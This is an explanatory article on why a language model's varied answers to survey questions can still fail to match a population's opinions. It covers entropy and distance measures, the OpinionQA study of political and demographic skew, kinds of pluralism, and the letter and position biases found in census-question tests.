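# Why varied language model outputs need not match a population's opinions

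## Two properties of a model's answers: variety and match

A large language model is a program that computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next in a text. It builds a reply by drawing from these probabilities one token at a time, so the same question can get different replies.

Researchers ask language models the multiple-choice questions that polling organisations ask people. Some want to know whose opinions a model expresses. Others hope to use a model in place of human respondents, for instance to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. Either way, they get a percentage for each answer option, and these percentages are the model's opinion distribution. The target population is the group of people they compare it with.

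Variety is how widely a model's answers spread over the options, and it is a property of the model alone. Match is how close the model's share for each option is to the target population's, so it can be measured only once that population is specified. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) call match "distributional alignment" in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. A model's answers can be exactly as varied as the public's even when the model gets the share of every option wrong.

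### Where a model's opinion distribution comes from

Researchers calculate the distribution of human answers by giving each respondent's chosen option a probability of 1 and the other options 0, then averaging over respondents with the survey's demographic weights. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, uses this method.

For a model there are two main routes. If the prompt labels the options A to D, researchers can read off the probabilities that the model assigns to those four letters as the next token, and rescale them to add up to one. Or they can ask the question many times and count. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, note that counting can approximate the probabilities where a company does not disclose them. (One can also ask the model to write down the percentages it expects from a population. That gives a described distribution, which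 can differ a good deal from the shares in the model's own answers.)

How concentrated the shares are depends heavily on training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and its training objective favours giving each continuation the frequency it has in the training data. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) therefore expect, in *Position*, a roadmap for building models that reflect differing values, that if people on the internet answer a question in a certain way 30 per cent of the time, the base model should tend towards 30 per cent too. The people who wrote the training text are a different population from the one a pollster samples.

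A post-trained model has been trained further, first on examples of good responses and then, usually, to maximize a reward that represents human or automated ratings. Wagner and Abend point out that this reward is given to each reply separately, never to a spread of replies. The policy that maximizes it therefore puts all probability on the single best-rated reply, and developers keep some spread only by adding a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. On this view, concentration is an expected result of the training rather than a malfunction. Similarly, if a coin lands on heads more often than tails, the best prediction for each toss is heads, even though some tosses will land on tails.

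The last setting is temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities just before it samples an answer. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely option more strongly, and higher values make the probabilities more equal without changing which option is most likely.

Variety and match both concern the option a model gives in its reply. Free-text replies can also differ in wording while giving the same answer. For example, "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" are different strings for the same outcome, so counting distinct strings would overstate how many positions a model takes. Mapping each reply to a stance before measuring spread avoids this problem.

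In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared models' advice with people's preferences on a large scale. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two opposed courses of action, and collected the preferences of ten people on each. They then drew 20 free-text replies per dilemma from each of 25 models at temperature 1, telling the models to commit to one action, and had another model classify each reply by the action it recommended. Where the ten people split evenly, a single model's replies still agreed with one another more than 91 per cent of the time on average. Twenty replies can differ in almost every sentence and still recommend the same action. Pooling models helped only a little. With one reply from each of ten model families, agreement never fell below 83 per cent.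 Ten people are a small sample, and some of the even splits must be due to chance in who took part, but such sampling error does not account for a gap of 40 points.

### One question, three models

Suppose a survey question on how worried people are about water shortages has four ordered options, and the population's shares are 0.50 for "very", 0.30 for "somewhat", 0.15 for "not very" and 0.05 for "not at all". We can compare this population with three invented models. The first has the same shares in reverse order, the second gives each option a share of 0.25, and the third always answers "very".

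Entropy measures how varied a set of answers is. If p is the share of answers that choose each option, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero if every answer is the same and, with four options, 2 bits if all four are equally likely. The population's answers have an entropy of 1.65 bits.

Three distances serve to measure match.

- Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It equals the share of answers that would have to change option to turn one distribution into the other.
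- Jensen-Shannon distance starts from the average of the two distributions. One takes the entropy of that average, subtracts the mean of the two separate entropies, and takes the square root. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1.
- The 1-Wasserstein distance uses the order of the options. It is the least total movement, in share times steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other, so moving an answer from "very" to "not at all" costs three times as much as moving it to "somewhat".

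With four options, the largest possible Wasserstein distance is 3. Dividing the distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) averages these scores over questions, and the OpinionQA benchmark reports its alignment scores on the same scale.

| Model | Shares | Entropy (bits) | TV | Jensen-Shannon | 1-Wasserstein | 1 − W/3 |
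|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always "very" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The reversed model has exactly the same variety as the population but the worst match in the table on every measure. The constant model, which has no variety, matches the population better on every measure and ties with the uniform model, the most varied, on the Wasserstein scale. They tie because their mean answers are equally far from the population's. If the options count as 1 to 4, the population's mean is 1.75, the uniform model's is 2.5 (0.75 too far towards "not at all") and the constant model's is 1 (0.75 too far towards "very"). The constant model also scores perfectly on a cruder test, which checks whether a model's most frequent answer is the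 majority answer.

The uniform model's score is somewhat suspect, because it has the lowest TV of the three but contains no information about anybody's opinion. The same thing happens with real data. Meister and colleagues averaged TV over questions and demographic groups and found 0.363 for a uniform baseline, against 0.550 for the token probabilities of GPT-4 and 0.495 for those of Llama 3 70B. The flatness of the population's answers matters as much as the flatness of the model's. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well the percentages written by one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, fitted their survey answers. Mongolia came second, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolian answers to the survey are close to uniform and a flat guess fits them well.

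Sampling more answers reduces noise, but the answers converge on the model's own distribution, not the public's. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would miss it by an average TV of 0.115 through chance alone. For the water question, the figure is about 0.11, and it falls to about 0.01 with 3,000 draws. The reversed model's distribution is 0.60 away from the public's, and increasing the sample from 30 answers to 3,000 measures that distance more precisely without reducing it.

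*Sample What You Say* (2026) reports a stricter version of this test. The prompts gave the desired probability of every option to three decimals, and the researchers drew 250 answers per prompt. On questions from the cross-national collection GlobalOpinionQA, the median gap, which the paper reports as excess TV, was still 0.26 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B before any special training. Neither the number of draws nor a lack of information about the target can explain this gap. Both models are small, so the size of the gap may differ in larger ones.

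### Why the implication runs one way

A good match does guarantee roughly the right variety. For two distributions P and Q over M options, a standard inequality states:

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ TV · log₂(M − 1) + h(TV)

where h(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂(1 − t) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability t. Jabbour and Datta (2023), in *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities*, attribute it to the information theorist Imre Csiszár.

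The short proof in Sason (2012), *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, shows where the two terms come from. If we draw one answer from the population and one from the model, and link the draws so that they agree as often as the shares allow, they differ with probability TV. To work out the person's answer from the model's, we first need to learn whether the two differ, which takes at most h(TV) bits on average. If they do, M − 1 options remain, and identifying the right one takes at most another log₂(M − 1) bits. The two entropies therefore differ by at most the average total number of bits.

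With four options, a TV of 0.01 caps the difference in entropy at about 0.10 bits, and a TV of 0.05 caps it at about 0.37 bits, which is fairly loose on a scale that ends at 2 bits. No tighter cap is possible using TV alone, because some pairs of distributions reach it exactly. This happens when one distribution puts all its probability on a single option and the other moves a little of that probability to the remaining options in equal shares.

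The inequality makes variety a necessary condition for a close match, because TV cannot be small if the entropies differ a lot. In the water example, any model that always gives the same answer must have a TV of at least 0.42 from the population. Liu and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.77 for the public's answers to the World Values Survey and of 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities of three post-trained models. This gap alone is large enough to rule out a close match.

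Equal entropy, however, does not guarantee a small TV. Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which option has which share; *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (2019) states this as invariance under permutation. The water question's four shares can be assigned to its four options in 24 ways, all with an entropy of 1.65 bits, but their TV from the population ranges from 0 to 0.60. The TV can be larger when the shares are more lopsided. If 97 per cent of people choose the first option and 1 per cent choose each of the others, a model that gives the fourth option 97 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent has the same entropy but a TV of 0.96.

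An identity in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) explains why entropy is the wrong tool for measuring match to a real population. The entropy of a distribution over M options equals log₂ M minus the distribution's divergence from the uniform one. Entropy therefore measures how closely a model's answers match an imaginary population that divides equally over the options. Raising the model's entropy moves its answers closer to that population, but the real population may be divided quite differently.

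A different decomposition shows how much of a mismatch variety could account for. Yang and Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation*, set out a known result for the 2-Wasserstein distance, the version in which cost grows with the square of the distance moved. Its square splits exactly into three parts:

W₂² = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

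The σs are the two standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the two distributions' answers when each set is sorted from lowest to highest. This correlation equals 1 if one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. With the options scored 1 to 4, the results for the three models are as follows.

| Model | Mean | Spread | Shape | Total W₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 2.25 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 2.70 |
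| Uniform | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Always "very" | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.35 |

Only the second part of the error concerns variety. It is zero for the reversed model, whose error comes entirely from the mean and skew of its answers. For the uniform model, it is about 6 per cent of the total. Lack of spread makes up most of the error only for the constant model, and even there an incorrect mean accounts for over 40 per cent.

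The constant and uniform models no longer tie, because squaring gives more weight to the missing answers at the far end of the scale. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) proves that, for symmetric distributions, higher-order Wasserstein distances give relatively more weight to differences in dispersion. A ranking of models can therefore depend on the choice of distance.

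Standard deviation and entropy measure different kinds of variety. A public divided evenly between "very" and "not at all" has the largest possible standard deviation on the scale but an entropy of only 1 bit. The parts of this split also do not change independently in practice. Because a four-point scale has ends, flattening the reversed model into the uniform one also moves its mean towards the middle and halves its TV. Added variety can therefore improve a match by reducing a skew.

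One reason people readily confuse variety and match is that both fell together in much of the early evidence. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on GlobalOpinionQA. The Jensen-Shannon distance to American answers rose with post-training, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, while entropy fell. The inequality above does not support the inference from these results that restoring the entropy would restore the match.

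### Three kinds of pluralism, and whether to want a match

Measuring how well a model's answers match a population's opinions doesn't settle whether they should match. Sorensen and colleagues, who gave match its most widely used definition, treat it as one of three aims a developer might have.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question in its response. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policy ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a perspective on request, such as a philosophical school or a national culture, and answers faithfully from within it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each response with the same probability as a specified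 population would.

Only the distributional kind of pluralism is match in the sense used here, and a model can have either of the other two kinds without variety or match. Asked about water shortages, an Overton-pluralistic model might give the same balanced paragraph every time. Its replies would cover every viewpoint without varying, and they would not indicate what share of people holds each view unless the paragraph included those figures. A steerable model might imitate any group a user names well, yet strongly favour one side when no group is named. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions. They recommend the distributional kind for simulating populations and piloting surveys, and advise against it where behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

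They also raise two objections to matching. One is that it is proportional, so a harmful view held by 5 per cent of people becomes 5 per cent of the model's answers. They suggest allowing only reasonable answers and matching the population within that range. This deliberately gives up some of the match. If the fourth option is removed from the water question and the others are rescaled, the total variation distance is 0.05 even when the model matches the rescaled shares exactly.

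The second objection is that somebody has to choose the population, and a general-purpose assistant with users everywhere has no obvious one to match. In Sorensen and colleagues' figures, American and Japanese answers on GlobalOpinionQA are a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.26 apart, so a model that matched one country perfectly would be nearly as far from the other as the uniform model is from the public in the water example. Technical methods still require this choice. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a system that combines the outputs of several models, each representing a community, and its designers must supply the weights, such as the proportion of Democrats to Republicans. For many open-ended questions, no survey has recorded how often people give each answer, so there is no target to match.

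Taubenfeld and colleagues use the human shares as a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population. They worry that one model may advise millions of people and push them all the same way if it always takes the same side of an evenly balanced dilemma.

Wagner and Abend go further and think that sampling from a population is a poor way to represent it. Their example is the question of whether the Earth is flat or round. They use shares based on a 2022 survey of American adults: 80 per cent round, 10 per cent flat and 10 per cent unsure. A model that matched these shares would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. The variety would exist only across all the replies together, which no user sees. The model could instead give everyone the same information by telling each user that most people think the Earth is round, that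 the evidence supports them and that a minority disagrees.

The example also shows that the share of people who believe a claim can differ from the probability that it is true. A tenth of Americans may think the Earth is flat, but that is no reason to put the probability that it is flat at a tenth. Internet text is an even worse guide to probability, since people write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

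The word "calibration" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Sorensen and colleagues call a model well calibrated to a population when it gives each answer as often as the population does. Elsewhere in machine learning, a model is calibrated when its confidence tracks its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. If 10 per cent of a population says the Earth is flat, the probability of answering "flat" should be 0.10 under the first definition and practically zero under the second, so no single set of answer probabilities can meet both.

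Wagner and Abend accuse several papers of conflating the two, including the benchmark paper by Meister and colleagues. The charge seems too strong for that benchmark, which includes questions such as how likely Democrats are to read a given book. No option is the true one for such questions, so the only fact to get right is the share of the group that chooses each option. The objection matters when a model is supposed to inform its users about the world, but much less when it is supposed to simulate a survey.

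## OpinionQA: models compared with the American public

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from American opinion polls to nine language models and measured how closely the models' answers matched the public's. These models are long obsolete, but the results still matter because the models failed to match the public in opposite ways, some with widely varied answers and one with hardly any variation.

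Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research Center surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021, on topics including guns, race, privacy, food and family life. Pew, a polling organisation, gives these surveys to a standing panel of about 10,000 Americans, recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses. Between 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each survey. Pew also records their age, party, income, religion and eight other attributes, which define 60 demographic groups, so most questions come with an opinion distribution for the whole public and one for each group.

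The four base models were ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. Ada had 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and davinci had 175 billion. The other five models were post-trained. They were j1-grande-v2-beta from AI21, and text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from OpenAI. Text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people rate highly.

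### How the score works

The researchers took each model's opinion distribution from the next-token probabilities of the answer letters. They dropped the "refused" option, which has no place on an ordered scale, and then rescaled the remaining probabilities.

This step discards quite a lot for some models. The base models put between 13 and 21 per cent of their answer probability on refusing, compared with 2 per cent for text-davinci-003 and 1.5 per cent for Pew's respondents. Some of the probability also goes to tokens that aren't answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues report that the letters received at least 30 per cent of it on average, so a weak model's opinion distribution may reflect only a minority of the responses it would have written.

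The options then get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, in the order Pew lists them, except that a hedge such as "neither good nor bad" gets the average of the other numbers. Dividing the 1-Wasserstein distance by its maximum, N − 1 for N options, and subtracting the result from 1 gives each question's score. The alignment score is the average over all questions.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* reprints a Pew question about what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. "A top priority" got 53.8 per cent of answers, "an important, but not a top priority" 34.0, "a lower priority" 8.2 and "should not be done" 3.9. A hypothetical model might give these options 30, 40, 20 and 10 per cent.

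The easiest way to find the distance is to compare running totals. After the first three options, the public's totals are 0.538, 0.878 and 0.960, and the model's are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. The gap at each option is the share of answers that must move between that option and the next. The gaps are 0.238, 0.178 and 0.060, which add up to a distance of 0.476. Dividing this by 3 gives 0.16, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.84.

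On the same question, a model that always answers "a top priority" scores 0.79, a model that gives each answer equally often scores 0.71, and a model that always answers "should not be done" scores 0.21. A score near 0.8 therefore does not mean 80 per cent agreement.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance over total variation because total variation ignores the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" are equally wrong by total variation. On the Wasserstein scale, with four options, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

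The choice also affects the scores of models with no variety. If a model always gives one answer, its distance is the average number of steps between that answer and the ones people gave. The median answer makes this average smallest, so the most common answer can score worse. Suppose 40 per cent of people choose the first of four options, 10 per cent the second and 25 per cent each of the others. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.55, while one that always picks the second, the least popular, scores 0.62. The score alone therefore can't show whether a model has found the most common answer.

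### Whose answers the models were closest to

Each of the 60 groups matched the public better than any of the nine models did. A large group such as white Americans resembles the public partly because it makes up so much of it, but this can't explain the result for small groups such as Hindus. Across all topics, most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, one of the two parties' most divisive topics.

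OpenAI's post-trained models matched the public's opinions least closely. When Santurkar and colleagues repeated the test with the answer options in random order, these four models scored 0.66 to 0.71 for similarity to the public, compared with 0.80 to 0.81 for the four base models.

Comparing the models with individual groups is more informative. These are some of the scores for political ideology and family income, with the answer options in their original order.

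| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $50,000–75,000 | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.702 |
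| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The base models spread their answers over the options, and their opinions were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that all four had learned from similar snapshots of the internet, and therefore from similar writers.

But ada has the highest score in every row, ahead of a model 500 times its size. This is probably not because ada had the most information about Americans. It may just have spread its answers more evenly, which can produce a fair score without any information about people (the uniform model scores 0.71 on the education question). The same effect may explain part of the group pattern, if poorer and more moderate people are more evenly divided in their answers.

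The order of the groups is different for text-davinci-003, which is closest to liberals and people with high incomes. It also scores higher against people with a postgraduate degree (0.716) than against people who did not finish high school (0.684), whereas ada scores lower against the first group (0.800) than the second (0.835). The study is best known for this skew in text-davinci-003.

Text-davinci-003 matches liberals better than it matches other groups, but it matches them less well than davinci or ada does (0.721, against 0.774 and 0.798). The match fell for every group, and it fell most for conservatives.

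Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble the workers who rated replies for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The researchers don't claim that the raters caused the skew, since OpenAI has not published who rated replies for its commercial models. They also say that all the models represent people over 65 poorly. Their tables show this clearly for the base models (ada scores 0.800 for people over 65 and 0.828 for those under 30) but barely for text-davinci-003, which scores 0.698 and 0.700.

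The skew also varied by topic. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal overall but came closest to conservatives on religion. Within each demographic attribute, one group was closest to text-davinci-003 overall. Averaged across attributes, that group was also the closest on only 57.5 per cent of topics.

It is unclear how much of this is due to post-training. Text-davinci-002 and 003 descend from a code model, code-davinci-002, so they differ from davinci in more than their post-training. AI21's pair of models gives a cleaner comparison, and the effect there was small. The base model, j1-grande, scored 0.810 against moderates, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.804.

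### The majority-answer test

Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 have similar scores when compared with moderates, 0.716 and 0.705, but text-davinci-003 was the only model in the study to put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option for most questions. People's answers vary much more, even within one party on a topic such as guns. Such a model might be wrong about people's opinions, or it might give the most common answer and leave out all the others.

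To find out which, Santurkar and colleagues made a second version of each group's distribution that keeps only the majority answer. They did this with temperature, the same setting that sharpens a model's probabilities, but applied it to the human shares. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, the sharpened share is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

They used a temperature T of 0.001, which raises every share to the power of 1,000 before rescaling. Even a lead of 50.1 to 49.9 per cent then becomes 98 to 2, and the 53.8 per cent share who called education spending a top priority becomes almost 100 per cent.

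They then scored each model against both versions. The education question shows how the two scores separate the possible explanations.

| Model | Score against real shares | Score against majority-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a top priority" | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Always "a lower priority" | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The sharpening helps only a model that always gives the majority answer. It hurts a model whose answers vary a lot, as well as one that consistently gives an unpopular answer.

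On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers came close to those liberals and moderates would give if everyone in each group chose the group's majority answer. It gave Joe Biden, for example, an approval rating of over 99 per cent. Most Democrats did approve of Biden, so comparing only majority answers would have made the model seem very representative of Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues call the result almost a caricature of the group, because it leaves out the Democrats who disapproved.

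Post-training could plausibly produce this even with the penalty that keeps a model near its earlier version. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and then rescales. If the base model gives two answers equally often and one gets 0.1 more reward, then with β = 50 that answer's share rises from 50 per cent to 99.3 per cent. A slight majority among the people who rated the replies could produce that difference in reward, and the policy would then give the majority's preferred answer nearly every time.

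### Prompting for a group

If a model's default answers are skewed, a user might still get a group's views by asking for them. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 questions where the groups often disagree. They described the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. For each question, they kept the prompt that scored best. This favors the models, because picking the best prompt requires knowing the human answers.

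All the models except ada improved somewhat, but the disparities between groups remained because in most cases every group gained by about the same amount. With prompting, davinci still ranged from 0.807 for atheists to 0.877 for people who had not finished high school. Text-davinci-002 had the narrowest range, from 0.795 to 0.828. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives.

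*Speak vs. Know* similarly concludes that, in the later literature, personas and examples narrow the gaps without closing them. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group does not necessarily restore variety either. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), 57 of 100 pairings of a persona with an OpinionQA question produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

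The reason prompting falls short is less clear. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked inside models, rather than at their replies, for knowledge of 22 demographic groups' opinions. The distributions they extracted matched the human ones 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' outputs did, so missing knowledge of the groups cannot fully explain the shortfall.

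Dierking and colleagues found that training can make prompting less effective. They trained recent models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4, to favour one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Pew questions on which the majorities of two demographic groups disagree. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, which is unusual in commercial post-training, so the effect in ordinary models could be much smaller.

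### What the score leaves out

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers against optimising its score indiscriminately, partly because a model that perfectly matched public opinion would also reproduce people's prejudices. They also have doubts about prompting models to represent particular groups, since a model that reflects each user's politics could reinforce echo chambers.

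The human data have limits too. The questions are in English, and the respondents live in the United States. Survey respondents also adjust their answers when one answer seems more respectable than another, and this has happened in the Pew panel.

Santurkar and colleagues leave open a more serious question, whether a model's choice among four letters predicts what it writes in conversation. Dierking and colleagues found that, partway through training, some of their models would no longer pick the opposing side's option on a multiple-choice question but could still argue for that side in open-ended writing. With more training, they lost this ability too. A multiple-choice test may therefore exaggerate how one-sided a model is, at least partway through training.

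### Later results on American opinion

The skew that Santurkar and colleagues found also appears in a model several generations newer. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran 1,506 OpinionQA questions on GPT-4.1, a post-trained OpenAI model from 2025, and scored it in much the same way. It matched Democrats at 0.709 and Republicans at 0.662. Both the match and the lean had hardly changed from text-davinci-003, which scored 0.718 and 0.679.

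Other American data suggest that most developers' models share the lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 policy questions to place models from 2025 and 2026 on the same left–right scale as 60,000 respondents to the Cooperative Election Study. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo and two others were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. On average, Grok models were more conservative than any other company's. A position on this scale measures only skew, so two models could share a position even if one gave varied answers and the other always gave the same ones.

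Results differ when researchers ask a model to write down the percentages it expects. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) did this with five models and OpinionQA's groups. The average alignment score, out of 100, was slightly higher for people under 30 (85.1) than for people over 65 (82.7), and slightly higher for college graduates (83.8) than for people who had stopped at high school (82.3). Claude 3.5 scored between 92 and 93 for all four age groups, but only 88.8 for people who had not finished high school. These scores are for the percentages models wrote down, and the models' own answers may lean much further.

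Part of the lean may come from reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared several of them with OpinionQA's respondents. The reward models differed in how well they matched people, but the order of demographic groups, from best matched to worst, was nearly the same for all of them. Language models trained on rewards that favour the same groups could well end up with similar leanings, though the comparison doesn't show whether a reward model's preferences carry over to the finished model.

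It is hard to measure how far training amplifies a model's preferences, because training also changes the model's confidence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses only the OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale. Its main measure is an agreement score. A score based on whole distributions leads to the same overall conclusions, but it shifts the estimates of amplification by different amounts for different training methods, because the methods leave models with different levels of confidence.

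Graham and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to separating skew from the rest of the mismatch. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers that leaned left or right, then tested the copies on OpinionQA. The economics sets had 200 questions each. The "music, right" set had 100 conversational music questions, with answers in the voice of a conservative country music fan.

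| Training set | Democrats | Republicans | Difference | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.05 | 0.688 |
| Economics, left | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.07 | 0.669 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.724 | 0.690 | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Economics, right | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.01 | 0.708 |
| Music, right | 0.619 | 0.677 | −0.06 | 0.644 |

The right-leaning economics answers almost removed the partisan gap but raised the score against the whole public by only 0.02. The balanced set raised the score by the same amount but closed less of the gap. Ada, a 350-million-parameter model, had scored over 0.80 against both parties. Most of GPT-4.1's distance from the public must therefore come from something other than its preference for one party, most likely from answers that are too concentrated.

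## The census survey test: near-uniform answers

Ada's high scores on OpinionQA suggest that a model can look representative simply by spreading its answers evenly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this with questions about facts instead of opinions. They asked 43 language models 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs every year. The topics include sex, age, health insurance, employment and income.

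Census data suit this test because they include answers from about 3.2 million people and the share of people giving each answer varies widely between questions. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. If a model's answers depend on the content of a question, they should be split on the question about sex and one-sided on the question about giving birth.

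The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included both base and post-trained ones, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The researchers read the answers from the next-token probabilities of the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had. They divided each entropy by its maximum, so that 1 means a uniform distribution however many options a question has.

The spread of a model's answers depended on something other than the question's content. Each model's entropy was similar for the questions on sex, health insurance and childbirth. Entropy differed far more between models, and it rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, whatever the question.

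### Separating content from order and letters

Much of the effect came from a tendency to choose the letter "A". To measure it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed each question with its options in every possible order, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query. They then averaged the probabilities in two ways.

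Averaging by letter reveals the bias. If letters and order had no effect on a model's answers, each of k letters would have an average probability of 1/k, so any excess for "A" is the model's A-bias. Averaging by answer cancels the bias and leaves the effect of content, which the researchers call the adjusted response. Three invented models illustrate this with the childbirth question.

| Model | P("A") if A is "yes" | P("A") if A is "no" | Average for letter "A" | Average for answer "no" |
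|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the letter | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Follows the content | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Follows both | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the answer labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which often put nearly all their probability on one letter. It was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. Reversing the two options of the question on sex would be enough to make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one, or the other way round.

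In this test "A" always came first, so a preference for "A" could be a preference for the first option. In a further experiment on five families of base models, the researchers shuffled the letters and the order independently. Both biases appeared on most questions. The letter bias was more common, and the position bias shrank more as model size increased.

Models may favour the answer label "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When "I", which is even more common at the start of a sentence, replaced "B" as a label, small models switched to favouring "I". Using letters that are about equally common, such as "R", "S" and "N", reduced the letter bias somewhat, but the position bias then grew.

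Averaging over orders gives a model that always answers "A" an exactly uniform adjusted response, even though its answers to any single prompt never vary. A model that is undecided in every order also has a uniform adjusted response. An adjusted entropy of 1 therefore means only that the content of the choices has no net effect on the answers. Somebody who asks the question repeatedly may still get the same reply every time.

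### What remained after the adjustment

After adjustment, the base models' responses had an entropy of about 1 on every question and at every model size. The rise in entropy with size disappeared, so it must have come from the order and letter biases.

Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, which suggests that the questions' content had some influence. Their answers were still generally spread more evenly across the answer options than the public's, and becoming less uniform mostly did not bring them closer to the census. Post-training clearly reduced the distance from the census only in the largest models, those above about 70 billion parameters.

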